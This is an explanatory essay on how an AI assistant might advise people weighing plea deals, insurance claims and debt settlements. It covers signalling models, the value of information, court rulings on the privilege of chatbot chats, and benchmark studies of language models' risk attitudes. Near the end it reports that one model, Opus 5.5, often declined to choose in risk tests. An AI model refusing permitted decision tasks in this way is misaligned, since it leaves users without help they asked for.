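Little and Simpson also consider prosecutors whose careers benefit from winning trials. These prosecutors may take their strongest cases to court and press defendants in the weaker ones to plead guilty, so an acceptable offer from one of them is a sign of a weak case.

### When the side making the offer knows more

*Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems* is a working paper version of a model that Reinganum and Wilde published in 1986. In the model, the better-informed side moves first. The plaintiff knows the true loss and makes a demand, while the defendant knows only the range of possible losses. Economists call this a signalling model because the defendant can try to infer the loss from the demand.

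Suppose only the claimant knows whether a loss is $4,000 or $8,000, a court would award the full amount, and a trial again costs each side $1,000. If the insurer knew the loss, it would pay up to $5,000 for the smaller one and $9,000 for the larger. But if it accepted every demand for $9,000, every claimant would ask for $9,000. A claimant with the smaller loss can ask for $5,000 and be sure of getting it, or bluff by asking for $9,000. If the insurer refuses the bluff, the claimant goes to trial and ends up with $3,000. Bluffing yields more than $5,000 on average if the insurer accepts more than a third of the high demands. To deter bluffing, the insurer has to refuse at least two-thirds of them, even though everyone who makes them is then telling the truth.

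In this outcome, the insurer can infer the exact loss from the demand, but honest claimants with large losses often end up in court because the insurer can't take their word for it. They would do better if they could prove the loss, so collecting receipts and repair estimates may help a user more than writing a persuasive letter. Reinganum and Wilde also found outcomes in which claimants with different losses make the same demand, so the insurer learns nothing from it.

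The same reasoning applies when the institution knows more than the individual. In a survey of the economics of settlement, Daughety notes that defendants may understate their own liability, which gives plaintiffs a reason to resist low offers. In Reinganum (1988), *Plea Bargaining and Prosecutorial Discretion*, prosecutors know how strong their evidence is and defendants know whether they are guilty. Prosecutors drop some cases because the defendant is too likely to be innocent, and in the rest, the sentence they offer reveals the strength of the case.

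### What an 18-month offer means

In the plea example, the chance of conviction was 45%. Suppose that figure averages two equally likely kinds of case, strong ones with a 70% chance of conviction and weak ones with a 20% chance, and that prosecutors offer 18 months in 30% of strong cases and 80% of weak ones. Among 200 defendants, 100 of each kind, prosecutors make the offer to 30 facing strong cases and 80 facing weak ones. By Bayes' rule, a defendant who gets the offer has a 30/110, or about 27%, chance of facing a strong case. That lowers the chance of conviction to 0.27 × 70% + 0.73 × 20%, or about 34%.

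That chance of conviction is below the break-even probability of 37.5%. The expected sentence at trial falls from 21.6 months to 16.1, so a risk-neutral defendant, who cares only about the average result, should now refuse the offer. Of the 90 defendants who did not get the offer, 70 face strong cases, so their chance of conviction is 59% and they should become more pessimistic.

This result depends entirely on the office's policy. If an office offers everyone 18 months, the offer reveals nothing about the strength of its case, and the estimate stays at 45%. If an office drops half of its weak cases and offers 18 months in every remaining case, the offer is bad news for the defendant, because the office reviewed the case and chose not to drop it.

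| How the office uses the 18-month offer | Strong cases | Weak cases | Chance of conviction after the offer | Expected sentence at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in weak cases | 30% | 80% | 34% | 16.1 months |
| In every case | 100% | 100% | 45% | 21.6 months |
| In every case, after dropping half the weak ones | 100% | 50% | 53% | 25.6 months |

An assistant rarely knows which row applies. Even if it knew that the office favoured weak cases, it would need fairly precise figures. If prosecutors made the offer in 45% of strong cases instead of 30%, the chance of conviction would be 38%, and accepting would again give the shorter expected sentence. An assistant that has no data on local practice should give the estimate it would have made without the offer and explain what could raise or lower it. A public defender who has seen hundreds of offers from the same office may know which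 explanation is more likely.

The office's policy doesn't matter if the offer is low or high enough. The expected sentence at trial is 9.6 months even if the case is weak, so a six-month offer is shorter than the expected sentence however strong the case is. An offer above 33.6 months is longer than the expected sentence even if the case is strong.

Gazal argues that very lenient offers can indicate weak evidence, because defendants with a good chance of acquittal won't plead guilty for a small discount. The paper repeats an example from the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, in which a San Francisco prosecutor offered a man charged with kidnapping and rape a plea to simple battery. He would have served at most 30 days. His lawyer was confident of an acquittal, and the prosecutor seems to have agreed, but the man replied, "I can't take the chance." The leniency was evidence of a weak case, but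 if a rape conviction had meant ten years, even a 1% chance of conviction would have made the offer worth accepting on prison time alone.

Prosecutors have reasons other than a weak case to be lenient, such as a shortage of time for trials. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* describes three defendants who refused large discounts. Weldon Angelos turned down 15 years and received 55, Joseph Tigano turned down 10 and received 20, and Brian Whitton turned down 5 and received 15. All three cases ended badly for the defendant, so they don't show how often refusing works, but they do show that a large discount doesn't always mean the prosecution's case is weak.

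### Bluffs, extra charges and deadlines

An institution that expects people to judge the strength of its case from its offers can try to mislead them. *Guilty Plea*, an encyclopedia article, defines plea bargaining as the exchange of "any actual or apparent concession" for a guilty plea, and some concessions are only apparent. For example, a prosecutor gives up nothing by dropping a charge on which no jury would have convicted.

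Even when the other side spends money on a case, the case may be weak. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) describes a model in which plaintiffs can invest in preparation before the defendant makes an offer. Those with large losses usually invest, and some with smaller losses copy them to get a better offer. A debt suit is even weaker evidence of a strong case, because most borrowers never respond, so a debt buyer can profit from suing even without documents to prove the debt.

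Friedman's *In Defense of Plea Bargaining* describes overcharging, in which prosecutors add charges they don't expect to prove so that pleading guilty to a lesser one looks attractive, even to an innocent person. Suppose the 48 months in the plea example consist of 30 for the main charge, with a 45% chance of conviction, and 18 for an added charge, with a 10% chance. A defendant who applies 45% to the full 48 months expects 21.6 months and accepts the 18-month offer. Calculating each charge separately gives an expected sentence of 0.45 × 30 + 0.10 × 18 = 15.3 months, so refusing looks better. An assistant should therefore estimate the chance of conviction on each charge separately and ask whether the sentences would run one after the other.

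A short deadline can stop a defendant from learning something that would change the decision. It may also be a sign that the prosecution's case is weak, since a prosecutor whose main witness is wavering has a reason to want a quick plea. But many offices set deadlines routinely, and then the defendant can't infer anything about the case from the deadline.

Refusing an offer doesn't always end the bargaining. Daughety and Reinganum report that civil cases tend to settle either early or just before trial, as Kathryn Spier's 1992 model of repeated offers predicts. Prosecutors, however, have an incentive to keep their word about final offers. Gazal points out that a prosecutor handles many cases and can build a reputation for going to trial whenever a defendant refuses. An assistant needs some evidence of how a prosecutor's office has behaved before treating its deadline as a bluff.

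### If many people used the same assistant

If thousands of defendants took advice from the same assistant, prosecutors could adapt their offers to it. A prosecutor could describe a case to the assistant as the defendant would and see which offers it recommends accepting. Gazal notes that a prosecutor who knew the longest sentence a defendant would accept could offer just below it. Prosecutors usually don't know that limit, so they tend to offer shorter sentences to reduce the risk of refusal. If the assistant told every defendant with a 45% chance of conviction to accept anything below 21.6 months, prosecutors could raise their offer from 18 months to 21. Similarly, if an assistant said that appeals over bills below $200 were not worth the effort, insurers could deny those bills with less risk of an appeal.

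Prosecutors could adapt to an assistant that infers the strength of their case from their offer. Suppose the assistant learned that 18-month offers went mostly to defendants with weak cases against them, and told everyone to refuse. The prosecutor's office could then make the same offer in more of its strong cases. If it raised that share from 30% to just over 43%, the chance of conviction at trial for defendants who received the offer would exceed 37.5%, and the assistant would have to recommend accepting again.

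In signalling models, the side receiving offers sometimes refuses the more demanding ones, which discourages the other side from overstating its case. Refusing leaves the receiving side no worse off on average, because it is indifferent between those terms and going to trial. Real defendants are rarely indifferent, so an assistant that told some users to refuse good offers in order to get better offers from prosecutors in future would harm those users to benefit others. It should give each user the advice that best serves that user.

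A widely used assistant would also see many offers, so it could learn more about an office's policy than any one defendant could. This would require users' permission and reliable reports of how their cases ended. Confidentiality clauses in civil settlements would leave gaps in the data.

### Finding out before choosing

Finding out directly how strong the other side's case is can often be better than guessing from the offer. Under the first policy in the table, a defendant who refuses the 18-month offer can expect to serve 16.1 months. A defendant who first learned whether the case was strong or weak, and accepted only if it was strong, would serve 11.9 months on average, a little over four months less.

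Real evidence is less conclusive. If the evidence file pointed to the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth about two months. The defendant would accept the offer if the file suggested a strong case, because the chance of conviction would then be 50%, and refuse it if the file suggested a weak one, because the chance would be 24%. But if the offer were six months, the file would be worth nothing for this decision, because the defendant would make the same choice whatever it suggested.

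Defendants don't always have a right to this information before they plead. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that supports a defendant's innocence. But in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea agreement, evidence that undermines their own witnesses, which could include a witness's earlier, conflicting statement. Daughety and Reinganum note in *Reducing Unjust Convictions* (2019) that states have their own rules on what prosecutors must disclose and when.

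A defendant can't rely on the offer to reveal whether the prosecutor has evidence of innocence. Daughety and Reinganum compare three sets of disclosure rules in a model where the defendant doesn't know whether the prosecutor has found such evidence. Under two of them, the offer reveals whether it exists. Under the third, prosecutors who have it make the same offer as those who don't. An assistant that helps a user ask for the evidence should warn the user that prosecutors may withdraw the offer in the meantime.

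Sometimes people can see the evidence only after refusing an offer. Daughety and Reinganum's *Settlement and Trial* describes a 1989 model by Joel Sobel in which a defendant has to reveal its private information once the plaintiff turns down its first offer. In the model, this disclosure always makes a trial less likely and leaves the plaintiff better off. In a real civil dispute, a plaintiff also has to weigh the cost of continuing.

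The other side's case is easier to see in insurance disputes, because an American patient with private health cover can usually request the claim file for free before appealing. The file may show which rule the insurer applied and which document its reviewer thought was missing. If only a doctor's letter is missing, the patient can get one, and the appeal's chance of success may be far above the published average.

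The same method puts a dollar value on finding out whether a debt buyer can prove that it owns the debt. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the buyer has the documents, and a borrower who contests a $2,400 suit has a 90% chance of losing if the buyer has them and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Without knowing, the borrower would expect to owe $1,392 by contesting the suit and should take the $1,200 settlement. A borrower who found out first would settle if the documents existed and contest the suit if they didn't, and would owe $816 on average. Finding out is therefore worth the difference between $1,200 and $816, or $384, as long as the offer stays open.

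American borrowers can ask a debt collector to verify a debt. If they dispute it in writing within 30 days of the collector's first notice, the collector must pause collection until it responds. The response may do little more than confirm the balance, so the contract and the record of each sale of the debt may appear only if the collector sues and the borrower contests the suit. Asking for verification does not extend the court's deadline for answering a suit. An assistant must make this clear, because a borrower who waits for the documents could lose by default.

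### The risk of telling an assistant the facts

An assistant also needs facts from the user, and the other side may later obtain the conversation. In the *Heppner* case, Bradley Heppner consulted Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his chats, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats with Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

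Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claims of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection in February 2026. He accepted that Heppner had used Claude in anticipation of litigation, had included information from his lawyers, and had shared the results with them as he had intended, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026). But he rejected the privilege claim because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential, a finding he based partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, as McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) explains. He rejected the work-product claim because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026).

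Roth and Wexler object that attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, when these are necessary for getting legal help. The privilege can apply even if the client chose the helper. They would apply the same test to chatbots, though they concede that Heppner might still have lost. Their work-product argument is simpler because the federal rules expressly cover material that the parties themselves prepare. But the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has held that material a client prepares doesn't qualify.

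Several courts have since protected chatbot conversations in civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that AI material prepared by a plaintiff without a lawyer was work product, and that using a consumer chatbot did not waive the protection (Steptoe, *Public AI Use Not Privileged*). On June 3, 2026, a Texas judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations after reviewing them privately (Foley, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The plaintiff still had to say which of the documents exchanged in the case it had given to ChatGPT (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, 2026). On June 4, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, Jones Walker reports.

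These rulings give limited protection to someone weighing a plea. Criminal investigators can use search warrants, and Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 another federal judge in New York refused to block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations. Privilege does not prevent a seizure, though it can restrict what prosecutors may read afterward.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a lawyer or doctor. The strongest argument for it is fairness to defendants without lawyers. They may have only a chatbot with which to discuss a plea offer, and prosecutors who read that conversation would learn the whole defence strategy, whereas a conversation with a lawyer would be private. The legal scholar Ira Robbins opposes the idea, partly because people use chatbots for so many purposes that courts would struggle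 to decide afterwards when they were seeking legal advice. A broad privilege could also hide evidence of serious crimes. Roth and Wexler say a suspect in recent Florida killings asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and such prompts could be hidden. They would have courts apply existing law first and create a new privilege only if that proves inadequate. Their approach would leave many casual conversations unprotected, and users couldn't know in advance whether a court would protect a particular one.

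Until the law is clearer, an assistant should warn defendants before asking for details, and suggest that they tell a lawyer first if they have one. It should ask what the prosecutor can prove, not whether the defendant did it. The chance of conviction depends mainly on the evidence, so an admission would add little to the estimate and could do great harm. Suppose an admission would raise the chance of conviction from 34% to 90% if prosecutors read it. Even a 5% risk of their reading it would add more than a month to the expected sentence of a defendant who refused the offer.

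Users can also get into trouble by sharing the other side's documents. In December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, had violated a court order by giving an AI agent access to the company's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Before asking to see the evidence file, an assistant should ask whether a court order restricts who may see it.

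## Fitting the advice to the person's attitude to risk

Two defendants with the same offer and the same chance of conviction can have good reasons to choose differently. In the plea example, a 45% chance of 48 months averages 21.6 months, which favours the 18-month offer, but this comparison treats every month as equally bad. One defendant might lose her job and her flat in the first few weeks, after which each further month would do less harm. Another could cope with a year or so but would find four years unbearable because he would miss years of his daughter's childhood.

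### The same odds, opposite choices

Economists describe such differences with a curve. Suppose the harm of a sentence equals its length in months raised to a power, *a*. If *a* is 1, every month adds the same harm. If *a* is below 1, each month adds less harm than the one before, and if *a* is above 1, it adds more. The certainty equivalent of the trial, *c*, is the sure sentence the defendant would find as bad as going to trial. It satisfies *c*^*a* = 0.45 × 48^*a*, so *c* = 48 × 0.45^(1/*a*).

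| Value of *a* | Certainty equivalent of the trial | Break-even chance of conviction | Choice at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15.3 months | 50% | Refuse 18 months |
| 1 | 21.6 months | 37.5% | Accept |
| 1.5 | 28.2 months | 23% | Accept |

The woman who fears the first few weeks most might have an *a* of 0.7. She should refuse the plea offer, because going to trial is as bad for her as a certain 15.3 months, and the offer is 18. The choice changes at an *a* of about 0.81, so even a slight curve can reverse the advice.

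The curve also affects how much a better forecast would help. The plausible range for the chance of conviction was 30% to 60%. All of it lies above 23%, the break-even point for a defendant with an *a* of 1.5, so that defendant can accept without learning more. For a defendant with an *a* of 0.7, the range includes the break-even point, and more evidence could change the decision. All three defendants in the table should accept an offer of 12 months and refuse one of 30 months. An assistant needs to ask about a defendant's attitude to risk only when the offer falls between the two.

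### What each theory counts as a mistake

This calculation follows expected utility theory, in which a person gives each outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest average. The curve relating outcomes to values can have any shape, so none of the three defendants is making a mistake by this standard. It would be a mistake, though, to also care about how widely the possible outcomes are spread once the value of each one is fixed.

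Many people make choices that violate expected utility theory. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a test of this by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases the question is whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so the theory treats the two answers as inconsistent.

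The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits both answers. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting it. A cautious person's function shrinks that chance, for example by squaring it. At trial, the worst outcome is 48 months, and there is a 55% chance of serving no time. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.3025, so the trial counts as 48 − 0.3025 × 48, or about 33.5 months. The cautious defendant should therefore accept the 18 months, even if every month is equally bad. A bolder defendant who takes the square root of 0.55 counts the trial as about 12.4 months and should refuse. Buchak regards both as reasonable strategies for getting what one wants.

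Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people choose, not how they should. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and take risks to avoid a likely loss, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size.

The reference point alone can determine whether a defendant accepts a plea offer. Suppose the defendant has an *a* of 0.7, ignoring the theory's adjustments to probabilities. If she compares every outcome with being free, the trial is as bad as a certain loss of 15.3 months, so she refuses the 18-month offer. If she has already resigned herself to 48 months, the offer is a gain of 30 months and the trial is a 55% chance of gaining 48. With the same exponent applied to gains, that chance is worth a sure gain of only 20.4 months, so she accepts. This reversal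 is a mistake under both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, because the possible sentences are the same in both cases and the value of an option depends on the sentence she would actually serve.

### How lawyers value a trial

Legal scholars say plea bargaining happens "in the shadow of the trial" when the terms follow the expected sentence. Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014) tested this in *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"* with 1,585 practitioners (835 defence lawyers, 378 prosecutors and 372 judges). Everyone read about the same knifepoint robbery, but they randomly varied the defendant's criminal record and whether there was an eyewitness identification, a confession or a DNA match. Participants estimated the chance of conviction and the likely sentence, then named an acceptable plea.

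The average acceptable plea was 6.11 years, about 90% of the average expected sentence of 6.75 years. A defendant who insists on a discount from the expected sentence is mildly risk-seeking, so one could read the result as a taste for risk, but the discount depended on the evidence. The acceptable plea was 83% of the expected sentence with all three pieces of evidence and a long record, and 123% with none of the evidence and a short record.

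That pattern resembles prospect theory's prediction that people gamble when a loss is likely and play safe when it is unlikely. But it would also appear if practitioners started from a usual sentence for robbery and adjusted it too little for the strength of the evidence. After a correction for rounded estimates, a 10% rise in the chance of conviction raised the acceptable plea sentence by about 8% among defence lawyers and 12% among prosecutors, but less than 2% among judges.

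With the estimated odds and sentence held constant, male defence lawyers set their acceptable pleas 18% lower than their female colleagues did. A client may therefore get advice that reflects the lawyer's attitude to risk as well as the client's own.

Studies of real cases disagree. Bushway and colleagues review a 1986 study of robbery and burglary cases in which similar defendants had the same overall chance of prison whether they pleaded guilty or went to trial. But a 2011 study of Cook County, Illinois, found that plea sentences were longer on average than expected trial sentences. These defendants may have been averse to risk, mistaken about their chances or keen to avoid the cost of a trial. Plea records don't show which explanation is right, so an assistant could not learn defendants' attitudes to risk from the offers they accepted alone.

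### Refusing to admit a crime one did not commit

Innocent people are less willing to plead guilty, but some still do. In an experiment by Avishalom Tor and colleagues, 67% of guilty participants accepted a plea offer, compared with 20% of innocent ones. In another experiment, Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins accused students of cheating and offered them a deal that included a punishment. Among the guilty students, 89% accepted, as did 56% of the innocent ones.

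Lawyers are also more reluctant to recommend a plea when the client is innocent. In *Understanding Attorneys' Plea Advice*, Burke, Wilford and Yang (2025) showed 403 American attorneys an animated drug-possession case with a flashback that proved the client guilty or innocent. The client faced 2, 4 or 20 years at trial, and the prosecutor always offered half that sentence. Among attorneys with a guilty client, 62% recommended accepting the offer, compared with 23% of those with an innocent client.

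Attorneys were less likely to recommend accepting the offer when the client faced a very long sentence: 47% recommended it when the client faced 2 years, 49% at 4 years and only 30% at 20. The offer was always half the trial sentence, so a lawyer who cared only about averages would recommend accepting whenever the chance of conviction was above 50%, regardless of the sentence's length. The power formula also makes the length irrelevant, since it depends only on the ratio between the offer and the trial sentence.

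Burke and colleagues suggest that the attorneys balked at the threat because it seemed unfair. Everyone in their pilot test who rated the 20-year sentence called it excessive. The attorneys may also have doubted that a court would impose 20 years for drug possession. The threat still raised the longest plea sentence they would accept from an average of 8 months to 53. Most of the attorneys came from an online survey panel, and those recruited mainly through defence organisations and personal contacts were somewhat less willing to recommend the plea.

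Prospect theory offers one explanation for the effect of innocence. An innocent person's reference point is no punishment at all, so any plea is a loss, and people gamble to avoid losses. On this account, refusing reflects an attitude to risk, but that may not be the only reason to refuse. Suppose conviction were certain and would bring 20 months, and the prosecutor offered 18. Attitude to risk could not explain a refusal, because nothing is uncertain. To a defendant who still refused, avoiding a false confession would be worth at least two months in prison.

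An advisor should include such a value in the arithmetic as extra months added to the offer. If every month is equally bad, adding more than 3.6 months makes refusing better in the plea example. If the chance of conviction were 90%, the average sentence from going to trial would be 43.2 months, and refusing would be better only if the value added more than 25.2 months.

An assistant that mistook an innocent defendant's objection to pleading guilty for a taste for gambling could miss a good alternative. Some American courts accept an Alford plea, in which a defendant takes the conviction while maintaining innocence. That might satisfy someone who objects to confessing falsely, though not someone who objects to being punished at all. To learn which objection a user has, the assistant can ask whether anything about pleading guilty would trouble them apart from the punishment, without asking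 whether they committed the crime. It should also check whether an innocent user simply assumes that the court will see the truth, a forecast that the evidence may show is too optimistic.

### Policyholders, plaintiffs and borrowers

In civil disputes, the person is often averse to risk when the institution is not. *Risk-Preference Asymmetries in Class Action Litigation*, a 2005 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies prospect theory to lawsuits, where plaintiffs usually see a settlement as a gain and defendants see it as a loss. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which reverses their usual caution about gains and boldness about losses, so the predictions depend on the strength of the claim.

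| Claim | Individual plaintiff | Individual defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to succeed | Plays safe | Gambles |
| Unlikely to succeed | Gambles | Plays safe |

The note cites an experiment by Chris Guthrie in which people chose between a $50 settlement and a trial with a 1% chance of a $5,000 award, which is also worth $50 on average. Most plaintiffs (62%) chose the trial, while most defendants (84%) chose to pay the $50. Jeffrey Rachlinski found the opposite pattern for claims with a moderate or high chance of success, where plaintiffs tended to settle and defendants tended to choose trial.

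Companies come closer than individuals to deciding by the average outcome. They handle many disputes, their shareholders can spread their money across other companies, and liability insurance may cover a bad result. Managers can still be cautious for personal reasons, but an insurer facing one more $10,000 claim has little reason to fear losing it.

An insurer can profit from this difference. Suppose a policyholder has a 70% chance of recovering a $10,000 loss in court, so the claim is worth $7,000 on average before costs. If the policyholder's exponent for gains is 0.7, they would settle for about $6,000, which would save the insurer $1,000 on average.

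With the same exponent for losses, a borrower would seek risk instead of avoiding it. A 60% chance of owing $2,400 costs $1,440 on average, but this borrower would find it only as bad as owing $1,157 for certain. He would therefore refuse to settle for $1,200, even though refusing would cost him $240 more on average.

These predictions depend on what each person treats as a gain. The note argues that by the time of a lawsuit, injured people have usually come to terms with their loss, so they see compensation as a gain. A patient who received a hospital bill last week seems less likely to see it that way. So an assistant shouldn't assume a policyholder is cautious just because most plaintiffs with strong claims are.

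### Finding out a user's attitude

The simplest way to learn someone's attitude to risk is to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey that asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers predicted choices in experiments with real money. But people's ratings for different parts of life, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at only about 0.5, so someone who is careful with savings may take risks in court. There is also no obvious way to convert a rating of 3 out of 10 into months in prison. People may also overstate their willingness to take risks, although perhaps less so to a machine.

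The assistant can estimate *a* from the user's choices between gambles. Suppose it asks what sure sentence would be as bad as a 50% chance of 24 months. If the user answers 10 months, *a* is about 0.79, the trial in the plea example is as bad as a sure 17.5 months, and the user should refuse the 18-month offer. If the user answers 11 months, *a* is about 0.89, the trial is as bad as a sure 19.5 months, and the user should accept the offer. Few people could say reliably whether their answer was 10 months or 11.

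In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people avoided risk more when the money was real than when the choice was hypothetical, and they underestimated how much the stakes would change their behaviour. A user who sounds bold in a chat might therefore feel differently on the morning of the trial. Different ways of measuring risk attitudes can also give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles. Developers who use them anyway should keep the categories broad and the questions close to the real decision without duplicating it. Asking whether a user would rather have 18 months or a 45% chance of 48 only repeats the question they came with.

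Looking at a user's past decisions avoids the problem of hypothetical answers, but few users have faced the same choice before. Their earlier decisions may also reflect their circumstances more than their attitude to risk. A borrower who always settles may be unable to take a day off work for court, and a defendant who once pleaded guilty may have done so to get out of jail.

An assistant shouldn't use the average risk attitude of people like the user as its default. Some studies find that women are more risk-averse than men, although Clatterbuck and colleagues note that others dispute this. In plea bargaining, a default based on that finding could lead an assistant to advise women to accept longer sentences than men facing the same evidence.

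It may be more useful to ask what the user would lose in the first month of a sentence, and what they would lose only if they were away for four years. The answers show why the curve bends, and the user can check some of them, such as how long an employer would hold a job open. The assistant can then tell the user what it has inferred, for instance that they seem to find a trial about as bad as a certain sentence of 25 months, and ask whether that sounds right.

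### The models' own attitudes

If the assistant does not ask about the person's attitude to risk, its own default may decide the advice. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. The gamble was worth 10 tokens on average, but because the test used whole-token steps, a risk-neutral model would score about 9.5. Most of the models scored close to that when they chose for themselves.

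Some models became more cautious when they chose for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.6 to 7.8 tokens, Claude Opus 5's from 9.1 to 8.0 and GLM-5.2's from 9.5 to 8.3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. So a person would get different advice on the same gamble from different assistants. If Claude Opus 5 were as cautious about prison as it was about tokens, it would treat the trial in the plea example as equivalent to roughly 26 months in prison instead of 21.6. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a model might treat months in prison differently from tokens.

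The size of the stakes also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it gave up about 8% of that value for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. A test with small sums could miss how a model would behave when someone could lose their home.

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the models realistic decisions in areas such as medicine and farming, though none in law. Newer models from most developers treated these much like bare numbers. When OpenAI's models gave answers that followed the averages, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Ignoring the story makes a model predictable, but in a plea case the details it skips could include the defendant's job and children.

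Claude Opus 5 responded more to the details and was less stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by up to about 1.5 tokens when the researchers presented the same gamble differently, while those of the other three leading models in that test barely moved. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the accompanying figures measure variation, so they show the opposite. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often declined to choose, including 69% of the time when the tokens were for a person.

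A model's default attitude to risk may depend on whether it does the calculation before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that all twelve models tested were averse to risk when choosing between investments, the most averse nearly four times as much as the least. This appears to conflict with the finding of near-neutrality, but these were mostly older or smaller models, and they had to answer with a single token, which left them no room to reason. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier OpenAI models moved closer to neutral when they could reason before answering.

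Irrelevant details also affected the models' choices in the investment study. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. In Payne (2025), *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, five older models took more or less risk depending on whether a scenario described gains or losses. Two of them were also given the choices as bare mathematics, and the effect did not appear in that version.

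*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that five of six models kept nearly the same order, from boldest to most cautious, across three tasks. This suggests that a developer could measure a model's general attitude to risk, but would still have to test it on legal decisions. Developers can also change a model's default attitude, as Buchanan and Foster did when they trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion.

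Each of these defaults suits some users better than others. A model that follows the averages would advise all three defendants in the first table to accept 18 months, including the one who should refuse. The assistant should tell the user which attitude to risk it has assumed.

### When to defer and when to question

Clatterbuck and colleagues, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describe three policies for someone who takes risks on another person's behalf. The adviser can adopt the client's attitude to risk, apply a standard that everyone must follow, or use any reasonable attitude, including the adviser's own. The third policy is hard to defend for an AI assistant, because the length of a defendant's sentence could then depend on which assistant they used.

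The case for a common standard is strongest when a person faces many similar choices. Financial advisers often steer cautious clients towards shares because gains and losses partly even out over decades. The same reasoning applies to a chronically ill patient with twenty denied bills of $900 each. If each appeal had an independent one-in-three chance of success, appealing them all would recover $6,000 on average, with about a 1 in 3,300 chance of recovering nothing. An assistant should point this out to a patient who sees each appeal as a long shot. But most defendants will never face enough trials for their luck to even out, so this reasoning doesn't justify overruling someone who wants the certainty of 18 months.

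What looks like an attitude to risk may be something else, such as the effect of being detained before trial. Suppose a defendant is in jail, the trial is six months away and the time counts towards any sentence. An acquittal would then mean six months served instead of none, so the trial averages 0.45 × 48 + 0.55 × 6 = 24.9 months. An offer of 23 months would be worse than a trial for a defendant at home but better for one in jail, even if both find every month equally bad. The detained defendant can therefore prefer the offer without being timid, and an assistant would help him more by explaining how to ask for release than by urging him to be brave.

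Fear may come from a wrong forecast. A defendant may want to accept a plea offer of 18 months only because she believes that conviction is almost certain. If the best estimate is 45%, the assistant should tell her so. If she still prefers the offer once she understands the odds, the assistant should respect that, because fear of a long sentence can be a good reason to avoid the risk of one. When the deadline allows, it may help to ask her again the next day, since a decision made in panic may not last.

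A person's attitude to risk may also depend on how the question is worded. To check for this, the assistant can describe the trial first as a 45% chance of conviction and then as a 55% chance of acquittal. If the user would accept the offer after one description and refuse it after the other, they have not yet settled on an attitude for the assistant to follow. The assistant should show them both answers and ask which they stand by, because if it picked the description, it would in effect be making the decision for them.

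Some users will give no usable answer. Buchak has argued that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In plea bargaining, that rule would push people to plead guilty. With an *a* of 1.5, an assistant would tell every defendant in the example to accept anything below 28.2 months, including innocent defendants who would rather fight. A better response is to explain that the choice depends on how the user feels about a long sentence compared with a short one, and that 18 months is the better choice on average if every month is equally bad.

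The assistant should also keep what it learns about the user's attitude to risk out of any letter it drafts to the other side, since a prosecutor could use it to set a harsher offer.

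## Wording and displaying the odds

An assistant can express the same estimate to the defendant in the plea example as "a 45% chance of conviction", "45 of 100 similar cases end in conviction", "acquittal is slightly more likely" or "between 30% and 60%", or it can draw 100 figures or a decision tree. The defendant has to compare the estimate with the break-even probability of 37.5%, so wording that made 45% sound like 35% could change the decision.

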